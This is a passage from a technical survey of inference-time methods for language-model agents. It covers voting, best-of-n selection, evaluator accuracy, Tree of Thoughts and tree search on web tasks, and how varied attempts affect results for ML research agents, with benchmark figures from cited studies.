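where m is the number of possible answers and γ is the leader's margin over the runner-up. At the gate, γ is 0.2, so the bound guarantees a win for prying in at least 87 percent of runs with 101 votes. The true figure of 98 percent is higher because the bound is loose, but the bound shows how much depends on the margin. If the split were 51 to 49, prying would need roughly 10,500 votes to win 98 percent of runs. If the two actions were exactly equal, no number of votes would favor either.

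The derivation holds whether or not the winning action is correct. If oiling is the correct action, a single trace chooses it 40 percent of the time, but a vote of 101 traces chooses it only 2 percent of the time. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. A vote of 64 traces lowered accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. Both models are small and usually wrong on this benchmark, so voting should harm a smaller share of questions for a stronger model.

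Written reasoning has two opposing effects on voting. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent. Errors that match are harder for correct answers to outvote. But reasoning also made it about 2.7 times rarer for fewer than half the samples on a problem to be correct, so there were fewer problems where the errors could win.

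The table assumes that the model's preferences stay the same from run to run and that the votes within a run are independent. The votes are not independent if the program samples all its commands after one shared trace, because the trace largely determines the command. In the extreme case, every vote in a run is identical, and the agent pries in 60 percent of runs no matter how many votes it counts. A separate problem is that sampled candidates generally resemble one another, which makes the original split more lopsided before any vote.

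Ties matter mainly in small votes. With two votes and a coin toss to break ties, prying wins 60 percent of the time, the same as with one vote. A fixed rule can change the outcome. Bahuguna broke ties alphabetically, which at the gate would favor "oil" over "pry". Oiling would then win 64 percent of two-vote runs, despite being the less common choice. The tie rule barely affected the results in Bahuguna's study, which mostly used larger votes.

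### Best-of-n and the evaluator's favorite

Best-of-n can make a rare candidate win. Suppose 20 percent of the samples at the gate use lubrication, the rest use leverage, and the evaluator always scores lubrication higher. Lubrication then wins whenever at least one of the n candidates uses it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. That is 20 percent with one candidate, 67 percent with five and 99 percent with twenty.

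*BOND* (2024), a paper on training models to imitate best-of-n, gives a general formula that also covers ties. If π(y) is the probability of sampling a candidate y, its probability of winning is

P(y) = π(y) Σ p₍<₎ⁱ⁻¹ p₍≤₎ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where i runs from 1 to n, p₍<₎ is the chance that another sample scores lower than y, and p₍≤₎ is the chance that it scores no higher. Each term covers the case in which the first sample with the winning score is y, in position i. For lubrication as a whole, π is 0.2, p₍<₎ is 0.8 and p₍≤₎ is 1, and the sum gives 1 − 0.8ⁿ again.

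Adding candidates shifts the agent from mostly prying to almost always oiling or greasing, but it does not steadily make the agent's actions more varied. Counting only these two families, the entropy is 0.72 bits with one candidate and rises to almost exactly 1 bit with three, when each family wins about half the runs. It then falls to 0.91 bits with five candidates and 0.09 with twenty. Comparing one candidate with three would therefore suggest that breadth increases action diversity, while comparing one with twenty would suggest the opposite. With twenty candidates, the agent's choice of mechanism is almost completely predictable, even though its move away from the crowbar could look like greater exploration.

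Variety among the candidates also affects voting and best-of-n differently. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that best-of-n with a perfect evaluator succeeds if the correct answer appears even once, so spreading the samples over more answers can help. The same spreading can hurt voting, which succeeds reliably only when the correct answer is the most common one.

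Real evaluators make mistakes, which preserve some variety across runs. Suppose the evaluator follows its preference in three quarters of runs and picks a candidate at random in the rest. Lubrication then wins 20, 55 and 79 percent of runs with one, five and twenty candidates, and at most 80 percent with any number. The entropy with twenty candidates is 0.74 bits, nearly the same as with one, but lubrication has gone from the less common action to the more common one.

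Noise in the scores also reduces the benefit of searching many candidates. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated an evaluator whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. With 4,096 candidates, it achieved half the improvement of a perfect evaluator. Variety from scoring errors is therefore a poor substitute for deliberate exploration. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) aims to remove this variety by estimating which answer would win best-of-n most often.

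Ties can preserve variety even when the evaluator makes no errors. If "oil the hinges" makes up 15 percent of samples, "grease the latch" makes up 5 percent, and the evaluator gives both the same top score, the agent chooses them in a three-to-one ratio at any n. With twenty candidates, it oils the hinges in about 74 percent of runs and greases the latch in about 25 percent. If the evaluator consistently scored oiling slightly higher, the agent would oil the hinges in 96 percent of runs. An evaluator that scores every workable option equally thus allows more varied actions than one that always ranks them in the same order.

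In tests on web agents, the choice of evaluator has mattered more than the extra candidates. In *Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026), a model proposes three actions at each step, and a small network trained on earlier runs estimates which is most likely to lead to success. On the WebVoyager benchmark, which uses live websites, GPT-4.1 completed 82.4 percent of tasks when it proposed one action at a time. With three proposals, it completed 88.8 percent when the trained evaluator chose among them, but only 72.1 percent when the program chose at random. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much weaker agent, completed 38.8 percent with one proposal, 40.3 percent with a random choice among three, and 55.7 percent with the evaluator.

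### When many different commands are valid

Voting relies on equivalent answers being written the same way. Answers to arithmetic problems usually are, but an agent can often write the same action in several ways. Suppose 60 percent of the samples at the gate use the crowbar, split evenly among "pry the gate", "force the gate" and "lever the gate", while 40 percent are "oil the hinges". An exact-match vote gives each crowbar phrasing 20 percent and "oil the hinges" 40 percent. With enough samples, it almost always chooses the oil, although most samples use the crowbar.

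In Bash, a language for controlling a computer by typed commands, "ls -ltr" and "ls -trl" list the same files in the same order, but an exact-match vote counts them as different answers. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, found that with five samples per task, no single Bash program had the most votes in 86 percent of cases.

Voting over more candidates can even lower an agent's success rate. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), an agent sampled several actions at each step and executed the most common. On the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, its success rate fell from 22.6 percent with one sample to 15.1 percent with twenty. The paper suggests that votes split among actions that had similar meanings but different wording. On WebArena-Lite, going from ten samples to twenty made almost no difference.

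One remedy is to merge equivalent answers before counting. For some of its tasks, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model group the answers by meaning and choose the largest group. This would put the three crowbar commands in one group, but it could also merge commands that only look equivalent, such as pushing and pulling the gate.

Soft self-consistency samples several actions, scores each by the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, and executes the one with the highest score. It does not count matching actions, so an action can be chosen even if it appears only once. The score is the average token probability for Bash and ALFWorld, and the lowest token probability for WebShop, a simulated online store.

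| Success rate with CodeLlama-34B | Bash | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, most probable tokens | 27.1% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Exact-match vote, 10 samples | 28.7% | 18.0% | 20.5% |
| Soft self-consistency, 10 samples | 30.0% | 24.6% | 25.2% |

The advantage over voting on Bash is smaller than the variation between repeated experiments, and the WebShop test used only 50 requests. The pattern across the three tasks is more convincing than any single comparison. Using the model's confidence, expressed in words, as the score on Bash instead gave 27.6 percent, slightly worse than voting.

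This method is better suited to commands, but it does not make an agent's actions more varied. It is a form of best-of-n that uses the model's own probabilities as the evaluator. If the crowbar command makes up 60 percent of samples and always has the higher score, it is chosen whenever it appears. With five samples, it is chosen in 99 percent of runs, compared with 68 percent under a vote. In practice, the score can depend on the trace before the command, so the effect may be weaker.

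The same dependence is a reason to doubt that the 2024 gains carry over to models that reason at length. Althoubi fitted a formula that combined six signs of confidence to predict whether an answer was right. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer raised the predicted chance that it was right with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. Bahuguna found that when an answer from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the most common one, the model typically gave that answer a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the best alternative. The probability of the final words may reflect little more than the fact that the trace had already settled on an answer. Both studies used questions with fixed answers, so the method still needs testing on current agents.

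A program can also let the agent finish several runs and then take a vote on the final answers, so it doesn't need to match individual commands. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), this added at most 2 points of accuracy. The paper attributes the small gain to early wrong actions, which send several runs toward the same wrong answer. Agreement between runs was more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for raising accuracy.

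### Having a correct candidate and choosing it

A large and varied set of candidates is useful only if the selection rule can find a good one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between generating a correct candidate and selecting it. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 128 mathematics problems and sampled up to 10,000 solutions to each. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.44 percent with 10,000.

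They also tried choosing an answer in three ways: by a vote, by the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate responses), and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

When correct answers are rare, drawing more samples makes one more likely to appear but does not help it win a vote. If 1 percent of samples are correct, the chance of at least one correct answer is 63 percent with 100 samples and almost 100 percent with 1,000. But if the most common answer is wrong and makes up 30 percent of the samples, adding samples makes that answer more certain to win.

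Coverage would be misleading if the model had reached the right answers by accident. To check, the researchers read 105 traces that ended in correct answers to easier word problems and judged more than 90 percent of the traces sound.

Tests can close the gap when they identify a correct candidate. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 percent of issues with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it fixed 56 percent at least once, as judged by the benchmark's own tests. Weaker tests would make the successful attempts harder to identify, and even the benchmark's tests gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3 percent of issues.

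Even without such tests, better evaluators can recover much of the loss. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B and compared several selection rules on four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions.

| Selection rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
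| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weighted combination of evaluators (Weaver) | 87.7% |
| Coverage, equal to a perfect choice | 91.9% |

Weaver uses 33 reward models and language-model judges, turns their scores into pass-or-fail judgments, and discards the least useful. It estimates each evaluator's accuracy from how often the evaluators agree, and gives the more accurate ones more weight. This requires correct answers to only about 1 percent of the questions. The estimate assumes that the evaluators make independent errors, which is doubtful for language models with similar training. Three of the four question sets are multiple choice, where 100 random guesses would almost always include the right option, so coverage overstates the model's ability.

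Weighting votes by the model's own confidence has been much less successful. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, question set and model, and weighted voting was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of them. The two methods chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time. Weaver's gain came from evaluators that supplied information beyond the vote.

The gap persists with newer models. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 20 programs for each of 192 competition problems. Complete programs rarely match, so the same model compared them in pairs, and a statistical ranking combined the results. A single program was correct 61 percent of the time and the top-ranked program 72 percent, while coverage was 83 percent. On the hardest third of the problems, these figures were 11, 23 and 50 percent. In a separate test on 500 pairs, the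 model identified the better program 86 percent of the time when it compared the two directly, and 59 percent when it scored each program alone.

A small error rate can impose a low ceiling when correct candidates are rare. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes an evaluator that accepts correct candidates with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. If a share p of the candidates is correct and the program picks at random from the accepted ones, its success rate with a very large set approaches

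τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Suppose p is 0.1, τ is 0.9 and f is 0.1. With five candidates, coverage is 41 percent and the program succeeds 31 percent of the time. With twenty, coverage is 88 percent and success is 49 percent. The gap widens as candidates are added because half of all accepted candidates are wrong, which keeps success from ever exceeding 50 percent.

Drawing more samples cannot supply information that the model's proposals lack. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with a case in which one of several actions is bad and the model proposes them all equally often, whichever one is bad. More sampling will turn up every good action, but the counts don't show which action to avoid. The program needs other evidence, such as a test, a proof checker or the result of carrying out the action.

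Carrying out an action is often the most reliable way for an agent to test it, but the agent may not be able to undo it. *PlanDiv* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined this limit in simulated robots. A single candidate movement succeeded from 76 percent of starting positions, and at least one of eight succeeded from 86 percent. The simulator could return to the same position and try all eight, whereas a real robot must commit to one before it knows the outcome. In the gate example, a failed attempt with the crowbar could likewise bend the frame so badly that oiling the hinges no longer helps.

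## How tree search keeps, merges and discards branches

Tree search scores plans while they are unfinished, drops the weak ones and extends the rest, whereas voting and best-of-n compare complete candidates. This lets a program abandon a bad first step early, but a good plan has to pass several rounds of selection instead of one.

### Tree of Thoughts as an algorithm

Tree search dates from the early years of AI research. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, adapted it to language models. A "thought" in their method is a piece of text that moves a solution forward, such as an equation, a word in a crossword or a short writing plan. A state is the problem x together with the thoughts so far:

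s = [x, z₁, z₂, …, zᵢ]

The model generates several possible next thoughts from each state. It then scores the resulting states, and a search program selects which to extend.

Yao and colleagues generated long thoughts, such as writing plans, as independent samples, because these rarely coincide. They generated short thoughts, such as equations, together in one list, because separate samples would often repeat them. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, warns that a joint list often varies less in meaning than independent samples, because trained models favor a few likely lines of reasoning. Terwiesch and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the two methods directly, but they tested product ideas, not steps in a search.

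The model can score states by rating each one separately, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or by comparing several and voting for the most promising.

The search program then follows one of two orders. In breadth-first search, it extends every state it has kept by one thought, scores all the results, and keeps the best b, never returning to a state it has dropped. In depth-first search, it follows the most promising branch until the branch is complete or its score falls below a threshold, then goes back a step and tries the next option. Untried options stay available, but when a state scores too low, the program discards everything that could have grown from it.

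### Four first steps that become one plan

In the Game of 24, the player has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Each thought is an equation that replaces two numbers with their result, so a solution takes three thoughts. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, there are six pairs to start from and six ways to combine each pair (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), which gives 36 possible first steps. Over three steps, there are 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences. Suppose the model proposes only four of the first steps:

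| First equation | Numbers left | Second equation | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 19 − 13 = 6 | 4, 6 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | no route to 24 | |

The first two rows contain the same two subtractions in a different order, so they are the same plan, and both finish with 4 × 6 = 24. The third row gives a different expression, 4 × (9 + 10 − 13), but it also leaves 4 and 6 after two steps.

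Now suppose the program keeps two states per step. The evaluator rates the first two states "sure", the third "maybe" and the fourth, which is a dead end, "impossible". The third can reach 24, but the program drops it because the first two are rated higher. After the second step, both remaining branches have 4 and 6 left. The four first steps have become two copies of one plan, even though the evaluator never rejected a workable state.

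The second copy does no harm in this puzzle, because 4 × 6 = 24. If the shared state had been a dead end, the copy would have taken a place that could have gone to another plan.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on 100 relatively hard games with GPT-4, as it was in May 2023.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One reasoning trace | 4% |
| Vote over 100 traces | 9% |
| At least one of 100 traces correct | 49% |
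| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one state per step | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five states per step | 74% |

About 60 percent of the single traces had already failed after the first equation. When the program kept only one state, the model still compared several equations before each choice, and this alone brought success to 45 percent. Keeping five states raised it to 74 percent, so examining several options and keeping several options both helped.

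The tree search generated about as many tokens as 100 ordinary traces. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 review by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, estimates that the method takes roughly 100 times as much compute as a normal response.

Yao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time. The success rate was 64 percent when GPT-4 proposed equations and GPT-3.5 scored them, but 31 percent with the roles reversed, so finding good equations was harder in this game than recognizing them.

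### Search inside a reasoning trace

Newer models do some of this searching without a separate program. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined sample traces from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and found behavior that resembled tree search. The o1 trace included abrupt backtracking, while DeepSeek-R1 spent many steps evaluating its own work. Gemini made a mistake while checking its work and went back to the start, so an evaluation error can also lead a model to discard a branch within a trace.

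*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also describes systems that collect successful paths from a tree search and train a model on them, so that the model can later produce similar reasoning without the search. A current reasoning model has little need for Tree of Thoughts prompting on a puzzle that fits comfortably in one trace. Even in 2023, the method added little where the model was already good. For example, it raised GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 86 to 90 percent.

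However, a reasoning trace stores alternatives less dependably than a search program, which keeps a list of unexplored states and can return to any of them. A model reasoning in text may never return to an option it mentioned. *TreeFlex* (2026) combines the two approaches by letting the agent navigate an explicit tree while it researches a question. After reinforcement learning, the agent answered 48.8 percent of questions correctly on average, 7.3 percentage points more than a trained agent with the same context limit but no tree. Another agent without a tree could read about 254,000 tokens at once but reached only 42.7 percent, so a longer context did not make up for the lack of a tree.

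### Where a search loses its branches

Sharon describes Tree of Thoughts using terms from classical heuristic search and separates it into four components. The proposal mechanism generates next thoughts, the evaluation mechanism estimates how promising an unfinished plan is, the goal test checks whether a plan is a valid solution, and the search strategy determines which unfinished plan to extend next. In the Game of 24, the model proposes equations and rates the remaining numbers, a short program can check whether the final expression equals 24, and breadth-first search determines the order in which plans are extended.

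Separating these components helps locate a failure. If the model never proposes 13 − 9, better scoring can't recover it, but running the proposal step again might, because the same state can yield different thoughts each time. If the model proposes it and the evaluator rates it "impossible", more proposals of the same kind will probably get the same rating.

The search strategy has to handle duplicate states. Tree of Thoughts defines a state as a sequence of thoughts, so it treats the first two rows of the table as different states. In this game, a program can easily sort the remaining numbers in each state and merge the states that match. It needs to keep only one route to each merged state to write out the final expression.

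According to Sharon, reliably detecting duplicates is still an open problem for most tasks. Two plans worded differently may lead to the same state, and a program would have to work out the state each one leads to before it could tell. Merging too eagerly is also risky. Two routes through an online store may end on the same page with different items in the cart, and an agent that merged them could order the wrong items.

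Scoring errors cause larger losses because evaluators tend to repeat them. Suppose five branches could each solve a problem, and the evaluator has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The search would lose all five about once in 3,000 attempts if the errors were independent, but once in five if they all came from the same flaw in the evaluator.

This could happen with the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, because the only way to make 24 from them, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), produces fractions along the way. An evaluator that rates fractions as hopeless would reject every branch leading to that solution, and asking it three times for each state, as Yao and colleagues did, would only repeat the error. At the stuck gate, an evaluator that wrongly rated lubrication as useless would remove both oiling the hinges and greasing the latch, and the search might still keep five branches that were all ways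 to pry the gate open.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments with 5-by-5 crosswords, GPT-4 treated "agend", an obsolete word, as a misspelling of "agenda". The program discarded a state and everything beneath it when the model judged that a remaining clue had no possible answer, even though the grid was sometimes correct.

With this pruning, the program filled in 60 percent of words correctly and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Without it, only 41.5 percent of words were correct, but the search found full solutions to four puzzles, including three that the pruned search had not solved within its limit of 100 steps. Pruning therefore helped on average but made some solutions unreachable. The program also did not always return the best grid it had found. If it had, it would have solved seven puzzles with pruning instead of four, and four without pruning instead of one.

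All the implementations in Sharon's survey score unfinished plans with language models or other trained models, not with an explicit model of the problem, so errors of this kind are a general risk. Several systems have an exact test for finished solutions, but that test can't recover a branch that the evaluator has already removed.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measures how much tree search depends on its evaluator. A small code model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and programs for math problems. The paper compares tree search with re-ranking, a form of best-of-n that scores five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.

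They first simulated evaluators by taking scores based on the correct answers and randomly inverting some. When the scores were right at most 80 percent of the time, tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking. At 90 percent, its performance rose sharply and it began to do better. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as re-ranking.

One reason may be that errors accumulate along a branch, whereas re-ranking judges each candidate only once. If a correct partial program has a probability of 0.8 of surviving each of five rounds, it reaches the end only 33 percent of the time, and raising that probability to 0.9 increases this to 59 percent.

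Chen and colleagues then used language models as evaluators. On Spider, a collection of database questions, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct query above a wrong one 76.5 percent of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose from 67 to 90 percent when it received the results of running the queries and the program rejected any query that failed to run.

On Spider, tree search did not outperform re-ranking even with the best evaluator, a trained version of CodeLlama that also used query results. Re-ranking answered 70.3 percent of questions correctly and tree search 67.5 percent. When the evaluator's scores were perfect, re-ranking reached 71.0 percent and tree search 76.2 percent. The researchers examined 28 questions that re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong. In 17 of them, the evaluator had preferred a wrong query. Once an incorrect partial program received a high score, the search hardly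 explored anything else.

The 90 percent threshold comes from short programs and one version of tree search, so it may not apply to agents in general. In their survey, Wei and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final result, as in mathematics and coding.

### Searching through real web pages

An agent on a website usually learns what an action does only by taking it. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) therefore ran their search by taking actions on simulated websites that a program can reset. GPT-4o produced 20 responses for each page, and the five most common actions became branches. Unlike in a vote, an action that appears only once can get its own branch.

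GPT-4o also scored the pages. It judged 20 times whether the agent had succeeded (1), was on the way to success (0.5) or had failed (0), and the program averaged the results. The search explored up to 20 states, then took the agent to the one with the highest score. To move between branches, the program reset the site and repeated the earlier actions, so many branches involved real clicks. Only one sequence remained in the final run.

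On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks that involve images as well as text, success rose from 18.9 to 26.4 percent. On the text-based WebArena, it rose from 15.0 to 19.2 percent. The researchers then changed only the evaluator on a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks:

| Evaluator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgment | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a weaker model, 20 judgments | 30.0% |
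| GPT-4o, 20 judgments | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own test of success | 43.5% |

Improving the evaluator helped as much here as adding search did. But more than half the tasks remained unsolved even when the program could recognize success perfectly, so the search often did not reach a solution within its limits. When the same evaluator was used to choose among complete runs, the success rate leveled off at about 30 percent, below the 37 percent for tree search. That differs from the result on Spider, possibly because the web agent could drop a bad branch after seeing the page it led to.

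An evaluator can also end a search too soon. The program in this study treated the goal as reached and stopped as soon as the evaluator scored a page above a set threshold, so one score that was too high could discard every unexplored branch.

### When the environment can't go back

A reset erases the effects of abandoned branches, but most live websites don't offer one. If an agent places an order while exploring a branch, the order remains after the search abandons that branch. Even without such an action, a page may change between visits, and repeating the same clicks may lead somewhere else.

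*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a search program that favors reversible actions, such as scrolling and following links, and postpones those that might permanently change something. After executing an action, the program checks the browser's network requests to see whether the action probably changed data on the server. If so, it marks all earlier states as invalid and makes the current page the new root of the tree, which discards all earlier branches, however promising.

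To return to an earlier page, WebOperator first repeats the necessary steps in a separate browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy. If a page differs from its copy, it abandons the attempt. About 40 percent of the tasks it completed involved at least one return to an earlier page.

The researchers added WebOperator's components one at a time on 155 WebArena tasks, using GPT-4o. An agent that compared several actions at each step, with duplicates merged, completed 85 tasks (54.8 percent). Adding a simple tree search lowered this to 80 (51.6 percent), and the complete system reached 93 (60.0 percent). These differences are small enough that chance may explain part of them. Merging equivalent actions accounted for only two additional tasks. On the full benchmark, WebOperator completed 54.6 percent of tasks, compared with 19.2 percent in the 2024 study, partly because its basic agent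 was better.

Searching over larger steps can also avoid redundant branches. In *Plan-MCTS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make each branch a subplan, such as filtering results by price, and let a separate component work out the clicks. The program chooses among subplans using a version of the upper-confidence rule for bandits, which gives rarely tried subplans a bonus. This bonus grows as the program returns to the same state, so one poor score doesn't rule out a subplan for good.

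With GPT-4o, the method completed 39.2 percent of WebArena tasks, compared with 37.2 percent for an earlier system that searched over individual actions. It did worse on three of the five sites, so the advantage of larger branches is uncertain. The researchers also list an agent without tree search that reached 45.7 percent with GPT-4-Turbo.

A program can instead predict the result of each branch without executing it. *WebWorld* (2026) trained a model to simulate web pages and used it to look ahead on MiniWob, a set of simple web tasks. More elaborate searches improved only marginally on basic look-ahead, and the paper concludes that such simulators are more useful for producing training data.

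*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from letting the simulator consult the live system. The paper addresses shared workplaces and cloud services, where copying the environment may be impossible and one branch could delete a file that another needs. Before predicting the result of an action, the simulator looks up the relevant records without changing anything. It can follow a chain of records, such as from a customer to an account and then to the policy that applies. The program simulates several complete plans this way and selects one. This is best-of-n over whole plans, but it removes the same obstacle that limits tree search on live systems.

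On customer-service tasks for a simulated retailer, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 49.1 percent of cases with one simulated plan, 71.9 percent with four and 77.2 percent with sixteen. A simulator that worked from a fixed description of the environment reached 10.5 percent with sixteen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from 66.7 percent with one plan to 89.5 percent with sixteen. These results compare simulators, so they don't measure the advantage over an agent that acts and reads the real responses.

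## Whether more varied attempts give better results

A search that follows several lines at once uses experiments that could have gone to a single line, so variety is worthwhile only if it improves results more than those extra experiments would have. Agents that do machine-learning research are a good test case, because several approaches usually work to some degree and every run ends with a score. Such an agent proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next.

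### Varied first drafts on Kaggle

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analyzed 11,000 agent runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 competitions from the data-science website Kaggle. An agent gets a dataset and a goal, such as classifying images, and has 24 hours to train a model. The agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. The runs used six language models and took 264,000 GPU hours.

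Each run starts with up to five drafts. The researchers recorded which architecture each draft planned to use, such as a convolutional network or a set of decision trees, and measured the variety of these choices by their Shannon entropy. Agents with more varied plans won more medals. But the agents fell into two clusters. Those running o3 or either of two gpt-oss models did better and planned an average of 3.5 different architectures per five drafts, compared with 2.8 for those running Llama Maverick, Devstral or CWM. A stronger model may both know more architectures and write better code, so we can't conclude from the correlation that variety won the medals.

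To test whether variety improves results, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on 22 of the competitions, ten times each, in two versions of a search program called AIRA. AIRA normally encourages variety by describing the earlier drafts in the prompt for each new one. It also instructs the model to take different approaches and to write a very simple first draft, two moderately complex ones and two advanced ones. The low-diversity version kept the descriptions of earlier drafts but instructed the model to produce similar ideas instead of different ones, and it left out the instructions about complexity.

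The normal agents used at most two architectures in 40 percent of competitions, and the low-diversity agents did so in 70 percent. The share of attempts that won a medal was 6.9 percentage points lower for the low-diversity agents in the greedy version of AIRA, which always extends the best solution so far, and 8.4 points lower in the other version, which also extends some less explored branches.

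However, the new prompt also removed the instruction to start simple and build up, so some of the lost medals may be due to the missing simple draft or the missing advanced ones rather than to reduced diversity. The researchers acknowledge that side effects of the prompt are hard to trace. The experiment also only reduced variety below AIRA's normal level, so it is good evidence that pushing an agent to repeat itself does harm, but weaker evidence that an ordinary agent would gain from more variety.

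The share of competitions with a valid submission fell from 98 percent to 92 and 90 percent, mainly because of two competitions on text normalization, the task of converting written text into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use a model called T5 and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to fall back on. The researchers estimate that these two competitions explain about half the drop in medals, which would still leave an average drop of roughly 4 to 5 points on the other 20.

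In a separate test, changing the temperature had no effect on the medal rate. The researchers suspect this is because temperature also affects how well the model writes code.

### Six search strategies with the same model

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared search strategies more directly. They gave six agents the same language model, GPT-5.4, the same code editor and the same software for running experiments. Each of the 18 tasks starts from a working research program, such as one that trains an image classifier on very few labels, and the agent has 100 experiments to improve it. With three runs per agent and task, there were 324 runs. The score is

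improvement = max(0, (p_agent − p_baseline) / |p_best − p_worst|)

where p is the task's own measure, and best and worst are its theoretical limits. Raising accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 therefore scores 0.10. For measures where lower is better, the numerator changes sign.

The researchers embedded the agent's code after every valid experiment. They counted clusters of similar programs and recorded the greatest distance the agent reached from the starting program. They also calculated an effective dimension, which is about 1 when the programs vary along a single direction and higher when they vary along several.

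| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement | Clusters per 100 valid experiments | Farthest distance | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 4.7 | 139.6 | 1.45 |
| Autoresearch | keeps a change only if the score rises | 0.192 | 3.4 | 110.6 | 1.71 |
| AIDE | tree search from several drafts | 0.178 | 3.6 | 73.0 | 2.97 |
| OpenEvolve | evolves several populations of programs | 0.151 | 8.0 | 42.4 | 3.72 |
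| AI Scientist v1 | tests a list of ideas independently | 0.132 | 6.3 | 122.6 | 1.78 |
| AIRA | tree search with a bonus for rarely tried branches | 0.132 | 4.1 | 71.2 | 2.75 |

Autoresearch is a greedy hill-climber. It keeps one program, makes a change, and undoes it unless the validation score improves. Autoresearch nearly matched the most elaborate tree search despite producing the fewest clusters.

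OpenEvolve produced the most clusters but stayed closest to the starting program, possibly because of how its archive works. The archive keeps programs that differ in length and in how much of the text has changed, and neither difference guarantees a different mechanism.

Across all 324 runs, the number of clusters per valid experiment had almost no correlation with improvement (0.012). Results tended to be better when distance was greater (0.115) and when effective dimension was lower (−0.140), which means the search was more focused. Zou and colleagues treat both as significant predictors, but the correlations are weak. Neither passes a standard correction for the twelve measures they tested, which requires a p-value below about 0.004; the p-values were 0.039 and 0.011. When they split the tasks into two groups of nine, neither correlation was significant in either group.

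The lack of a correlation for clusters isn't conclusive either. Average improvements ranged from about 0.01 on some tasks to about 0.9 on one, so differences between tasks could hide an effect of variety within each task. Early progress predicted the final result much better. The best score so far, averaged over the whole run, correlated with the final result at 0.784. Part of that correlation is built in, because a run that improves early and keeps its lead also finishes high.

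### Why the benchmark's first version favored breadth

Seven months earlier, results on the same benchmark had favored broad exploration. In the October 2025 version of *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) compared three agents on eight tasks. The first AI Scientist, which tests many ideas in parallel, had the best result on six tasks, including one tie, and the highest diversity scores. Diversity and performance were positively correlated on six tasks, with coefficients as high as 0.96, and negatively correlated on the other two.

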